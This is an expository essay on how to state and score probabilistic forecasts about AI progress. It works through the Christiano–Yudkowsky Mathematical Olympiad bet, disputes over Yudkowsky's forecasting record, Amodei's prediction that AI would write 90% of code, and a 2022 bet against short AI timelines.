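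Some intelligence agencies have tried using numbers. The US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to a history published by the CIA. In a Canadian intelligence unit, the analyst Alan Barnes promoted the use of figures out of ten alongside verbal terms from 2004 to 2011. Staff resisted at first, according to Wintle and colleagues, partly because percentages might look like the product of scientific measurement. They grew used to the figures, and Barnes reported that people paid more attention to the judgments as a result.

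### When no single number seems right

A more philosophical objection is that the engineer may have no exact credence to report. John Stuart Mill thought probabilities worthless without plentiful data, and John Maynard Keynes wrote of some future events that "we simply do not know". Some philosophers today think that people with sparse evidence should have an imprecise credence, a range or set of probabilities with none favored over the others. On this view, the engineer's credence might be "between 10% and 40%", and reporting 25% would misrepresent it.

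Friedman and colleagues treat a range as equivalent to its midpoint, because a probability that is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range has the midpoint as its expected value. Defenders of imprecise credences will reply that "equally likely" brings back the precision they reject. This reply has some force as an account of belief, but it is less useful when an engineer has to act, because she must accept or refuse a bet offered at 25%, whatever her range.

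The view that a credence can be a range doesn't support using the phrase "low confidence". Someone whose credence is a range can state it in numbers, and a listener learns much more from "10% to 40%" than from the phrase. Scoring a range is harder. If the predicted event doesn't happen, the Brier score for "10% to 40%" is anything from 0.01 to 0.16, so the scorer needs a rule for choosing among those values. A one-sided statement such as "at least 16%" leaves an even wider range of possible scores. A forecaster who wants a single score can give the range together with the number she would bet on.

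### What the rounding study leaves open

Forecasters in the tournament gave numbers, which the researchers rounded afterwards. People who had to choose between "low" and "moderate" from the start might have thought about the questions differently. Friedman and colleagues answer that an analyst has to roughly estimate a probability before she can pick an official term. They add that nobody could measure the accuracy of words directly, since a "high confidence" forecast might mean 70% or 90%. Their method also assumes that readers take each category to mean its midpoint, but the quiz answers show that they don't. The midpoint of "improbable" in the US directive is 32.5%, while the median quiz-taker took the word to mean 10%. In this respect, the study probably understates how much vague language reduces accuracy.

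The evidence is also a limited guide to predictions about AI. The questions were geopolitical, and the forecasters were volunteers. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, whereas many disputes about AI concern events years or decades away. Losses were broadly similar across the tournament's shorter and longer horizons, but none of those horizons approached ten years. The w²/12 rule would still hold for a ten-year AI forecast if the forecaster were calibrated and her credences were spread evenly within each bin. But nobody knows whether anyone is calibrated about AI ten years ahead, and a badly calibrated forecaster might lose no accuracy by rounding.

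All of these measurements also depend on somebody supplying a number. In ordinary debate nobody does, and a speaker can choose the most flattering interpretation once the outcome is known. Suppose a commentator says of many AI developments that each one "could happen", and 40% of them do. Most quiz-takers put that phrase between 15% and 60%. The commentator recalls having meant 60% for the developments that happened and 15% for those that didn't. Scored on those recollections, the commentator averages 0.08, which is better than the 0.24 of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 40% every time. But readers deciding in advance whether to prepare for the developments could have used only the forecaster's 40%, because the commentator's figures did not exist yet.

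## The bet on AI and the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave different probabilities that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for pre-university students. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each country sends six contestants to the IMO to work on six problems, and roughly 8% of contestants win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The two men bet for intellectual credit, which Christiano proposed to count in bits.

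### From two worldviews to one question

Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful across the economy, at a pace that people could roughly extrapolate from past trends. Yudkowsky, who generally declines to put dates on AI developments, expected jumps that people could not foresee from any graph. Christiano wanted predictions on record because otherwise both men would keep treating every new development as evidence for their own views.

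Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a question to bet on. Yudkowsky listed events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years, or somebody spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. Both thought these events, if they happened at all, might come only shortly before AI transformed the world, which would be too late to settle their disagreement.

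Christiano first guessed that an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was "significantly more than 5 years away". He put the probability of a win by 2024 at about 1%, soon raised that to 2%, and put the probability of a win by the end of 2025 below 4%. Another participant mentioned that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, was about 8% by 2025. Yudkowsky thought 8% was too low and replied that his own probability was "at least 16%".

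Christiano then went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very strong automated theorem prover would have done in each. He found that he had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold, and two of the ten contests looked feasible. He settled on 8% for gold and 4% for solving the hardest problem. He published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022). The bet was on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the IMO could win gold under the contest's time limits.

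### The 2025 results

The last of those contests took place on 15 and 16 July 2025. A few days earlier, traders on the play-money prediction market Manifold put the chance at 45% in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an unreleased language model had solved five of the six problems. Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later. Each problem is worth seven points, so both models scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.

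OpenAI's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, describes two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Three former medalists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. The IMO's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, and the Manifold question resolved yes.

### One bit against an eighth of a bit

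The table gives the two men's scores, treating Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

| | Christiano, 8% | Yudkowsky, 16% | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, gold | 0.846 | 0.706 | Yudkowsky by 0.141 |
| Brier score, no gold | 0.006 | 0.026 | Christiano by 0.019 |
| Log score, gold | −3.64 bits | −2.64 bits | Yudkowsky by 1.00 bit |
| Log score, no gold | −0.12 bits | −0.25 bits | Christiano by 0.13 bits |

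Both men's Brier scores were much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% earns. Yudkowsky finished one bit ahead on the logarithmic score because he gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did.

Christiano stood to gain much less, because both men expected no gold. Christiano gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%, so it was only about 1.1 times as likely on Christiano's forecast as on Yudkowsky's. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.13 bits.

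These terms were fair to both sides. If Christiano's 8% was right, he had a 92% chance of gaining 0.13 bits and an 8% chance of losing one, for an expected gain of 0.04 bits. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, his expected gain was 0.05 bits. An observer who put the probability at 11.6% would have expected neither man to gain. The expected gains were so small that either man would have needed twenty or more independent questions like this one to expect to finish a full bit ahead.

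Christiano had made a similar calculation during the original exchange. He imagined eight events to which he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave 12%. If none of them happened, Christiano would finish ahead by a factor of two. If just one happened, Yudkowsky would finish ahead by a factor of about 1.6 (Christiano estimated 1.5).

### Bits as weights and as wagers

Christiano took his figures from a method called a mixture of experts. An observer who trusts the two men equally gives each a weight of one half and averages their forecasts, which makes the probability of gold 12%. When the outcome is known, she multiplies each man's weight by the probability he gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. After a gold medal, Yudkowsky has two thirds of the weight and Christiano one third. If there had been no gold medal, Christiano would have had 52% and Yudkowsky 48%.

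The new weights affect her later forecasts. Suppose Yudkowsky gives another event a 40% chance and Christiano gives it 10%. With equal weights she would have said 25%, but after the gold medal she says 30%.

The Kelly rule, under which a bettor chooses the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of his wealth, leads to the same ratios. If each man starts with 1,000 points, their bets match at a price of 12%, midway between their forecasts, with Christiano staking 333 points and Yudkowsky staking 45.

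| | Christiano's points | Yudkowsky's points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Gold | 667 | 1,333 | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 1,045 | 955 | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

The ratios match because a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability he gave the outcome divided by the market's probability, and the observer updates her weights the same way. A reader of Christiano's post worked through the same wager at slightly different odds and got ratios of about 2 and 1.08.

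### What "at least" cost

Yudkowsky's forecast of "at least 16%" could mean a credence of 17% or 70%, and he had said he would need to look into the matter before saying how much higher he would go. Christiano expected him to want more than one bit of credit if an AI won gold. He therefore invited Yudkowsky to name a higher number in public, so that Christiano would also get more credit if no AI won. After posting the invitation and emailing him, Christiano said he was treating the forecast as "16% flat". A higher number would have changed the stakes as follows.

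| Yudkowsky's stated probability | His credit for gold | Christiano's credit for no gold |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.00 bit | 0.13 bits |
| 25% | 1.64 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 40% | 2.32 bits | 0.62 bits |

The log score is proper, so Yudkowsky's best answer was the probability he believed, and the outcome doesn't show that he should have said 40%. If his credence was 25%, he could expect to outscore Christiano by 0.15 bits by saying 16%, by 0.19 bits by saying 25%, and by 0.12 bits by saying 40%. Saying 40% would have risked too much on an event he still thought unlikely. It would have been a better answer than 16% only if his credence was above about 27%.

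Because Christiano used the lower bound, Yudkowsky could not claim later that he had meant a much higher figure. Yudkowsky could also lose no more than an eighth of a bit, even if his real credence was 40%. Stating a lower bound therefore limits a forecaster's loss if the event does not happen, but also reduces their credit if it does.

### Which event had they predicted?

Both men gave probabilities, but they had not quite agreed on the event they were forecasting. Christiano took his definition from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that can win gold. Its rules require developers to make the AI open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky noticed this requirement just after giving his forecast, called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and limited his prediction to whether the technical capability would exist. Christiano did not care about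 the requirement either.

Under that condition, the 2025 results would not have counted because neither company had released its model. A separate market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, had about $1 million in trading and did rely on the Grand Challenge and a related prize to determine the answer. In its latest listed trades, a contract that paid $1 if the answer was no cost 99.9 cents.

The deadline was also unclear. Yudkowsky had written "by end of 2025" and suggested testing the AI on past problems kept out of its training data. Christiano required an AI built before the contest it entered, because a model trained in the autumn could have learned the July solutions from the internet. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued over whether a new model's success on the 2024 problems would count. One complained that the question favored yes,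 since a yes required an acknowledgment from only one of the two men.

Christiano replied that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone. He added that he would have said 10% if developers had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and much higher if any past contest had counted. A 10% forecast would have reduced Yudkowsky's credit for a gold from 1 bit to 0.68 bits. Both companies announced their results within a week of the contest, so the outcome was the same under either reading of the deadline.

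Shortly before the contest, Christiano published criteria for conceding the bet. The AI had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours and submit a single proof for each problem, with no credit for partial solutions. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

These conditions already covered much of what the mathematician Terence Tao said after the announcements. Tao warned that extra time, reworded questions or a choice among several attempts can turn a student who might miss bronze into a reliable gold medalist. He declined to comment on any result whose developers had not disclosed their methods before the contest. Christiano's criteria did not cover Tao's concern that teams might fail and never report it, but this didn't matter for the bet because one success by any company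 was enough.

Christiano's 4% forecast was about the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or was algebra in a year when problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases it was problem 3. In 2024 problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3, so under this rule it did not solve the hardest problem. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, and neither company's model solved it.

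The 4% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.0016, but it earned Christiano no credit against Yudkowsky, who had never given a probability for the hardest problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), considers the outcome of the bet "not super clear cut" for this reason. The unsolved problem supports part of what Christiano believed about AI and mathematics, but it doesn't change his score for the gold forecast, because his post gave the two events separate probabilities.

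### Updates written in advance

Christiano also described in his post how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, might rise from 25% to 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI capabilities advance very suddenly, might rise from 30% to 50%. A bronze or silver medal, which he thought much more likely, would change neither figure. He would make smaller changes in the same direction if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, as happened in 2025.

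Statements like these let other people check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent. As in the example of the engineer researching the dishwasher robot, the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to today's. If Christiano gave gold an 8% chance and would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% if an AI won it, he should have planned to lower it to 23.7% if no AI did. The same calculation for a hard takeoff gives 28.3%. His numbers also imply that he thought an AI was twice as likely to win gold if transformative AI was coming by 2040 (12.8%) than if it was not (6.4%).

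Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete, because hardly anyone had invested in automated theorem proving and so there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He wrote this more than three years before he lost the bet, when he expected to win, so it was not an excuse invented after the loss.

### How much one medal can show

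Christiano's post originally told readers to give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if an AI won gold. A commenter objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question and suggested factors of about 1.05 for a gold and 1.005 for no gold. Those factors would be roughly right if the two worldviews, properly worked out, implied probabilities of a gold of 9.5% and 9% instead of 16% and 8%. Christiano largely agreed, replying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while the more interesting question was whose model of AI was right. He moved the advice to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much.

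Christiano's own revisions support the objection. He moved from 4% to 8% within a week by looking through old contests, although no AI had improved in the meantime. The change improved his score by one bit, which equals the final gap between him and Yudkowsky. Another reader of the post forecast 30% and, when asked why, cited "just an intuition" that the task would be easier than most people thought. That reader finished 1.9 bits ahead of Christiano and 0.9 bits ahead of Yudkowsky.

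Just before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained why his initial estimate had been so low. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew, having competed at the IMO himself. Yudkowsky had also chosen to dispute the claim he found least plausible, which tended to select for Christiano's largest errors. Christiano attributed only part of the error to these causes, writing that public progress in AI mathematics had also been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

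The problems may have made the 2025 medals less informative. In *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the contest, Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. He did so almost entirely because the contest might contain few hard combinatorics problems, in which case a medal would reveal little new.

The 2025 contest turned out much like that, although the winners were language models and not AlphaProof. In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 50 is "brutal". The models solved the five problems rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, but not the sixth, which was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had included five problems rated 25 or below. In May 2025, Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof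 had solved one rated 40 the year before, so the models had not shown that they could solve harder problems than earlier systems. Burnham did see progress in reliability, because each model produced five proofs without a logical gap and had only one submission per problem.

Burnham's analysis is a good reason to limit how much the medals change anyone's forecast of transformative AI, but it is a weaker defense of Christiano's 8%. Christiano had written in 2022 that four contests gave an AI four chances at an easy one, so his forecast already allowed for the chance of an easy contest. He had mainly worried that a specialized theorem prover would win gold in a year when 28 points, or four complete solutions, were enough. The 2025 medals went to language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, in a year when gold required five complete solutions.

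## Claims of foresight without stated probabilities

Yudkowsky gave a number for the Olympiad, but he seldom gives one for AI in general. In April 2022 the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks, moved about five years closer. Yudkowsky remarked that a slightly better reasoner spends life watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". In May the median moved again after DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could hold a conversation, play video games and control a robot arm. Yudkowsky wrote that he "didn't update off this". He did not publish his own forecast on the question.

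The forecaster Jotto999 (2022) criticized Yudkowsky in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, comparing him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a possible recession, adds that nobody can predict when recessions will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls.

### Four conditions for a track record

According to Jotto999, people who want credit as forecasters need to register their forecasts in advance, include probabilities, and be clear enough that no one can dispute whether the event happened. They also need enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking. A dated, precise prediction without a probability meets only part of this standard, because other people can mark it right or wrong but can't tell whether the forecaster was calibrated.

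Clear forecasts are harder to write than they look. Even the AGI question on Metaculus had ambiguities that could have prevented it from resolving, and the forecaster Matthew Barnett had to propose clarifications. Jotto999, another forecaster, had heard people deny that AGI forecasts risk being ambiguous, on the grounds that everyone will recognize AGI when it arrives.

A forecaster can also be right without yet having a track record that shows it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, commented that he thought his AGI forecasts were better than the typical AGI forecast on Metaculus, but he would not claim a better track record because he barely had one and most of the AGI questions would not resolve for years. He thought outsiders could reasonably defer to Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great track record, and Jotto999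 changed "claimed" to "implied".

### A forecast in the form of a question

Yudkowsky replied that his April remark did contain a forecast. He had wondered whether Metaculus users would do better at predicting where their own forecast would be three years later. In his view this implied that the median would move again within three years, and it moved about as far again within a month. He claimed this as "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one".

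Eli Tyre, another reader, answered that if the median had stayed where it was, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten it. A reader called artifex added that most Metaculus forecasters would have predicted the same thing, since the median moves so much. Artifex gave an 80% chance that it would shorten by another five years within three years. The median was mid-2036 at one point in July 2022, had lengthened by seven years to mid-2043 by September, and had shortened by five years to early 2038 when artifex returned to the thread.

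Yudkowsky's taunt rests on a sound principle, since probabilities that drift the same way year after year are a sign of poor forecasting. But a forecaster can expect her median date to shift in one direction even when her probabilities are sound. Suppose she gives a 60% chance to AGI arriving in 2030 and 40% to 2060, and will learn next year which is right. Her median today is 2030, but there is a 40% chance it will move to 2060, so she should expect it to shift later by an average of 12 years.

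Metaculus forecaster David Johnston had predicted 2034 when the community's date was 2042, and he moved his date to 2026 after Gato. The question required a single system to handle language tasks and play a game, and he had doubted that anyone would soon bother to combine them. He therefore had a reason to change his date even if he had not underrated AI. Yudkowsky could have made his criticism testable by giving a probability that, by April 2025, the Metaculus median would be earlier than a particular year.

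### Reasons for withholding a number

Yudkowsky had explained his reluctance before the dispute. He considered naming particular years "cognitively harmful", and he avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities "for fear that my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". He also worried that AGI dates could harm people's mental health. He conceded that his behavior seemed to reveal a distribution with a median well before 2050.

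In survey experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, producing numbers magnified overconfidence, which gives some support to the fear about verbalized probabilities. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and asked how Yudkowsky could know that his intuitions were good without testing them. Yudkowsky could also write down a number for scoring and keep acting on his intuition. If the number turned out to be worse than the intuition, he would have evidence for his claim.

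The commenter adamShimi defended qualitative predictions. He argued that people can enter only fairly simple distributions on a forecasting site, and that someone whose real distribution is too complicated to compute may still be able to draw qualitative conclusions from it. He compared forcing a precise forecast in that case to picking one of an equation's many solutions and calling it "the" solution. He thought a reader could still test Yudkowsky by checking whether forecasters arrive, ten years later, at the position Yudkowsky already held.

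Jotto999 answered that a very uncertain person should give a wider distribution. That doesn't fully answer the point, because even a wide distribution has a definite shape. But adamShimi's proposed test has the weakness Tyre described, because someone must decide afterwards which of Yudkowsky's many statements to compare with which forecasts. Qualitative predictions are evidence, and some are very good evidence, depending on how much freedom the grader has.

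Other readers thought Jotto999 applied the standard selectively. One agreed that almost nobody's confidence rests on calibration data but thought the post focused far too much on Yudkowsky, since few people in his community have significant forecasting records and most other communities do worse. A defender of Yudkowsky said that Jotto999 held a radical view of forecasting that hardly anyone in the field tries to follow, and should argue for it openly instead of using it against one man. This defender guessed that a hundred predictions about narrow AI benchmarks would provide only 1% to 10% of the evidence for judging someone's reasoning about AGI.

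The charge is partly fair, but Jotto999 had a reason for singling out Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had mocked people for forecasts they had submitted for scoring, and he had also advised Christiano to start building a track record by saying what he thought was "bold and predictable about the next 5 years".

### Grading an old debate

Yudkowsky had told Christiano that, judged by what happened later, he "came off better" than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about whether AI would "FOOM", meaning that one system would improve itself so fast that it soon overtook the rest of the world. Readers of Jotto999's post tried to check the claim. Zack Davis quoted Hanson's prediction that AI able to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, would come well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. Language models have clearly falsified that prediction.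 Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky looked better on how soon powerful AI would come and on whether general methods would matter more than specialized engineering. But Yudkowsky had also imagined a team of about nine people quickly taking over the world with AI, and Christiano thought this looked even less plausible in 2022 than in 2008, because AI development had come to involve billion-dollar projects.

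Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, replied that small teams had still produced leading systems such as GPT-2. Ten months later Davis counted about 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. Christiano judged Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 disagreements better overall, but also said this kind of discussion mostly reinforced Jotto999's point. Without probabilities or agreed weights, readers can conclude that Yudkowsky won the debate if they care most about timing, or that Hanson did if they care most about the size of projects.

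Readers also found a few bets and trades. Yudkowsky bought stocks on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year. A public registry listed two bets he had lost and none he had won. In one, he risked 1 unit to win 20, which is a good bet for anyone who puts the chance of winning above 4.8%, so losing it is almost no evidence about his judgment.

### Garfinkel's list of failures

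In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's older claims in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. By then Yudkowsky was saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel wanted to persuade readers not to defer to Yudkowsky more than to other intelligent people who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

Garfinkel considered two of Yudkowsky's predictions fairly clear failures. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team would build an AI surpassing humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel's other examples were more disputable. He thought the FOOM debate counted against Yudkowsky because Hanson had put more weight on computing power and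 data, both of which proved central to later progress. In that debate, Yudkowsky had suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments for AI risk as much more conclusive than they were.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression. A reader of the LessWrong link-post asked why he hadn't avoided cherry-picking. Garfinkel later explained that he had looked for the main belief behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career and used the ones that came to mind. He said he had then dropped the claim that they were representative because he couldn't defend it.

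How much a list of failures shows depends on how its compiler chose them. Suppose two thinkers have each made 60 bold predictions, and one was right 42 times and the other 18 times. A critic who searches for six failures will find them in either record, so the list doesn't help tell the two thinkers apart. The same is true of an admirer's list of six successes. If the critic instead drew six predictions at random, six failures would be about 280 times as likely with the worse record as with the better one.

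Garfinkel's examples support his more modest conclusion, that the record is "at least fairly mixed", because a few clear failures are enough to show that. His advice about deference needs more evidence, because it depends on how often Yudkowsky was wrong compared with the other people a reader might trust, and some of those people have never made a bold prediction that anyone could check. Some of Garfinkel's critics argued that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record. Garfinkel replied that having an important idea first doesn't make a person's probabilities about it reliable.

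### How many questions make a record

Jotto999 did not say how many forecasts are enough. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and each event has an even chance of happening. One forecaster is calibrated and says 50% every time, while the other always says 60%. The first scores 0.25 on every question. The second scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.26.

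The calibrated forecaster therefore expects to lead by 0.01 per question. On any single question she is either 0.11 ahead or 0.09 behind, so the standard deviation of the gap is 0.10, ten times its mean. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.10/√n. The expected gap equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when n is 400. Under the log score, n must be about 395.

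More generally, if the calibrated probability is q and the other forecaster misses it by d, the expected gap is d² and its standard deviation is 2d√(q(1 − q)). The number of questions needed is 16q(1 − q)/d².

| Difference between the forecasts, near 50% | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 10 points | 400 |
| 20 points | 100 |
| 40 points | 25 |

A few dozen questions can thus expose someone who says 90% about events that actually have a 50% chance, but telling two fairly good forecasters apart takes hundreds. Distinguishing forecasts of 8% and 16%, as in the Olympiad bet, would take 184 such questions if 8% was right and 336 if 16% was. Even with 400 questions, the 50% forecaster in the example has only about a 50% chance of leading by more than two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% takes almost 800 questions. After 20 questions, the worse forecaster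 has a 41% chance of being tied or ahead.

Questions about AI are rarely independent, which makes the requirement much harder to meet. If the outcomes of every pair of questions have a correlation of just 0.05, and one forecaster is too optimistic about AI on all of them, 400 questions provide about as much evidence as 19 independent ones.

By this standard, the 2008 debate, the two lost bets and Garfinkel's six examples are far too little evidence to rank Yudkowsky against anyone of similar ability. His defenders can also cite the calculation, because a person could answer AI questions on Metaculus for years without producing enough results to distinguish him from a slightly worse forecaster. Some people had told Jotto999 that short-term questions can't reveal judgment about the long term. Jotto999 replied that people who are calibrated on three-year questions should still have a better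 chance on thirty-year ones than people who are not. That is plausible, but checking it would take hundreds of resolved thirty-year AI forecasts, which nobody has.

### Amodei's 90 percent

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted how much code AI would write and by when, but gave no probability. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". Earlier in the conversation, he had given a confidence of "70 or 80 percent" to a broader claim, that within about two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work a person can do on a computer.

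The six months in Amodei's prediction ended in September 2025. The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude cited industry surveys and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. Jessica Taylor, who evaluates AI predictions every year, marked the prediction "False in the relevant sense" in *2025 in AI predictions* and wrote that the number of lines was not a relevant measure. A reader asked whether it was clear that Amodei had not meant lines.

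In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt applied the prediction only to Anthropic, which he considered a charitable reading. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that the company's staff merged into shared code. If he also counted useful code that nobody merged, such as single-use scripts, the share was probably closer to 90%. The same reader of Taylor's review doubted that Anthropic was the charitable choice, since AI might write a larger share at companies that produce routine software.

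That same month, Amodei told an interviewer that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether AI now wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it did on many teams but "not uniformly". A company can have many such teams and still be far below 90% overall.

Later figures were higher, but they don't all measure the same thing. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, as saying that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. Four months later, the company's own count put the share at more than 80% of merged code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A footnote explains that leaders' estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code, and that the lower figure misses some of Claude's work. Montoro (2026), in *Claude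 escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing put the share above 90% in September 2026 without specifying what counts as a contribution.

| Whose code, and what counts | When | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, code in production | Autumn 2025 | 20–25% |
| All companies, all code | Autumn 2025 | About 40% |
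| Anthropic, merged lines | October 2025 | About 50% |
| Anthropic, all useful code | October 2025 | Closer to 90% than 50% |
| Anthropic, merged lines | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Anthropic, "contributions" | September 2026 | Over 90% |

Amodei was wrong about the date on most of these readings, though on the broadest reading of Anthropic's code he may have been right or only slightly early. Greenblatt expected a reasonable version of the prediction to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. Greenblatt's forecast is also hard to grade, because "over 80%" in May doesn't establish whether merged lines had reached 90% by June.

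Even a correct percentage may not describe the change listeners had in mind. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), John Gruber of the blog Daring Fireball revisited the prediction after a year. He thought AI might well be writing 90% of new lines by then but called Amodei's remarks "facile", because people were using AI to write programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers keep writing 100 lines a day and AI adds 900, the AI share is 90% although AI has replaced none of their work. Anthropic reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the 80% share applies to that engineer, the lines not credited to Claude could be up to 1.6 times all the code a typical engineer merged per day in 2024, though some of those lines are auto-generated.

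To score the prediction, a grader must also supply the missing probability. Greenblatt took "three to six months" to imply a median of about 4.5 months, and therefore around a 65% chance that the event would happen within six. A grader who thinks Amodei was nearly sure of the range would assign 90% or more. The table compares Amodei with a hypothetical rival who gave the same event a 25% chance.

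| Probability imputed to Amodei | Amodei's Brier score if the answer is no | Rival's lead if no, bits | Amodei's lead if yes, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.91 | 1.68 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.91 | 1.85 |

Greenblatt estimated that he had won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, which matches the second row. A grader who assumed Amodei meant 90% would nearly triple Greenblatt's lead, and one who counted every useful script might reverse the result. The twelve-month prediction is even harder to score, because "may" fits almost any probability. Greenblatt noted that people often left the word out when they repeated the claim, which turned a possibility into a confident forecast.

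Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she evaluated overestimated AI progress, but warned that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. Greenblatt worried that criticism like his would discourage executives from making specific predictions, and he promised to praise those who made them. He asked Anthropic for predictions with clear criteria about the next 3 to 12 months, including which engineering tasks AI could do alone and how much it would speed up the company's engineers.

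## The 2022 bet against short AI timelines

People who bet must agree on the event, the deadline and the odds in advance, which avoids much of the trouble graders had with Amodei's prediction. In April 2022 the forecaster Matthew Barnett and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet to anyone who expected dangerous AI within a few years. They were responding to a LessWrong post, *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). EA is effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on reducing AI risk. The post's author gave a probability of more than 30% that only "3-7 years" remained until AI systems became extremely dangerous. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was "strongly overstated" and were willing to stake up to $1,000. The author withdrew the call for an alarm the next day but stood by the probability.

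### Seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would occur by 1 January 2026. For a deadline of 1 January 2030, they wanted 3:1 odds, with the other side risking three dollars for each dollar of theirs.

| Milestone | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | An average above 80% in every subject |
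| A very large training run | More than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or $1 billion at cloud-computing prices, to train one model |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | Above 90% without a calculator |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | Above 80% on the competition-level problems, with one attempt each and every test passed |
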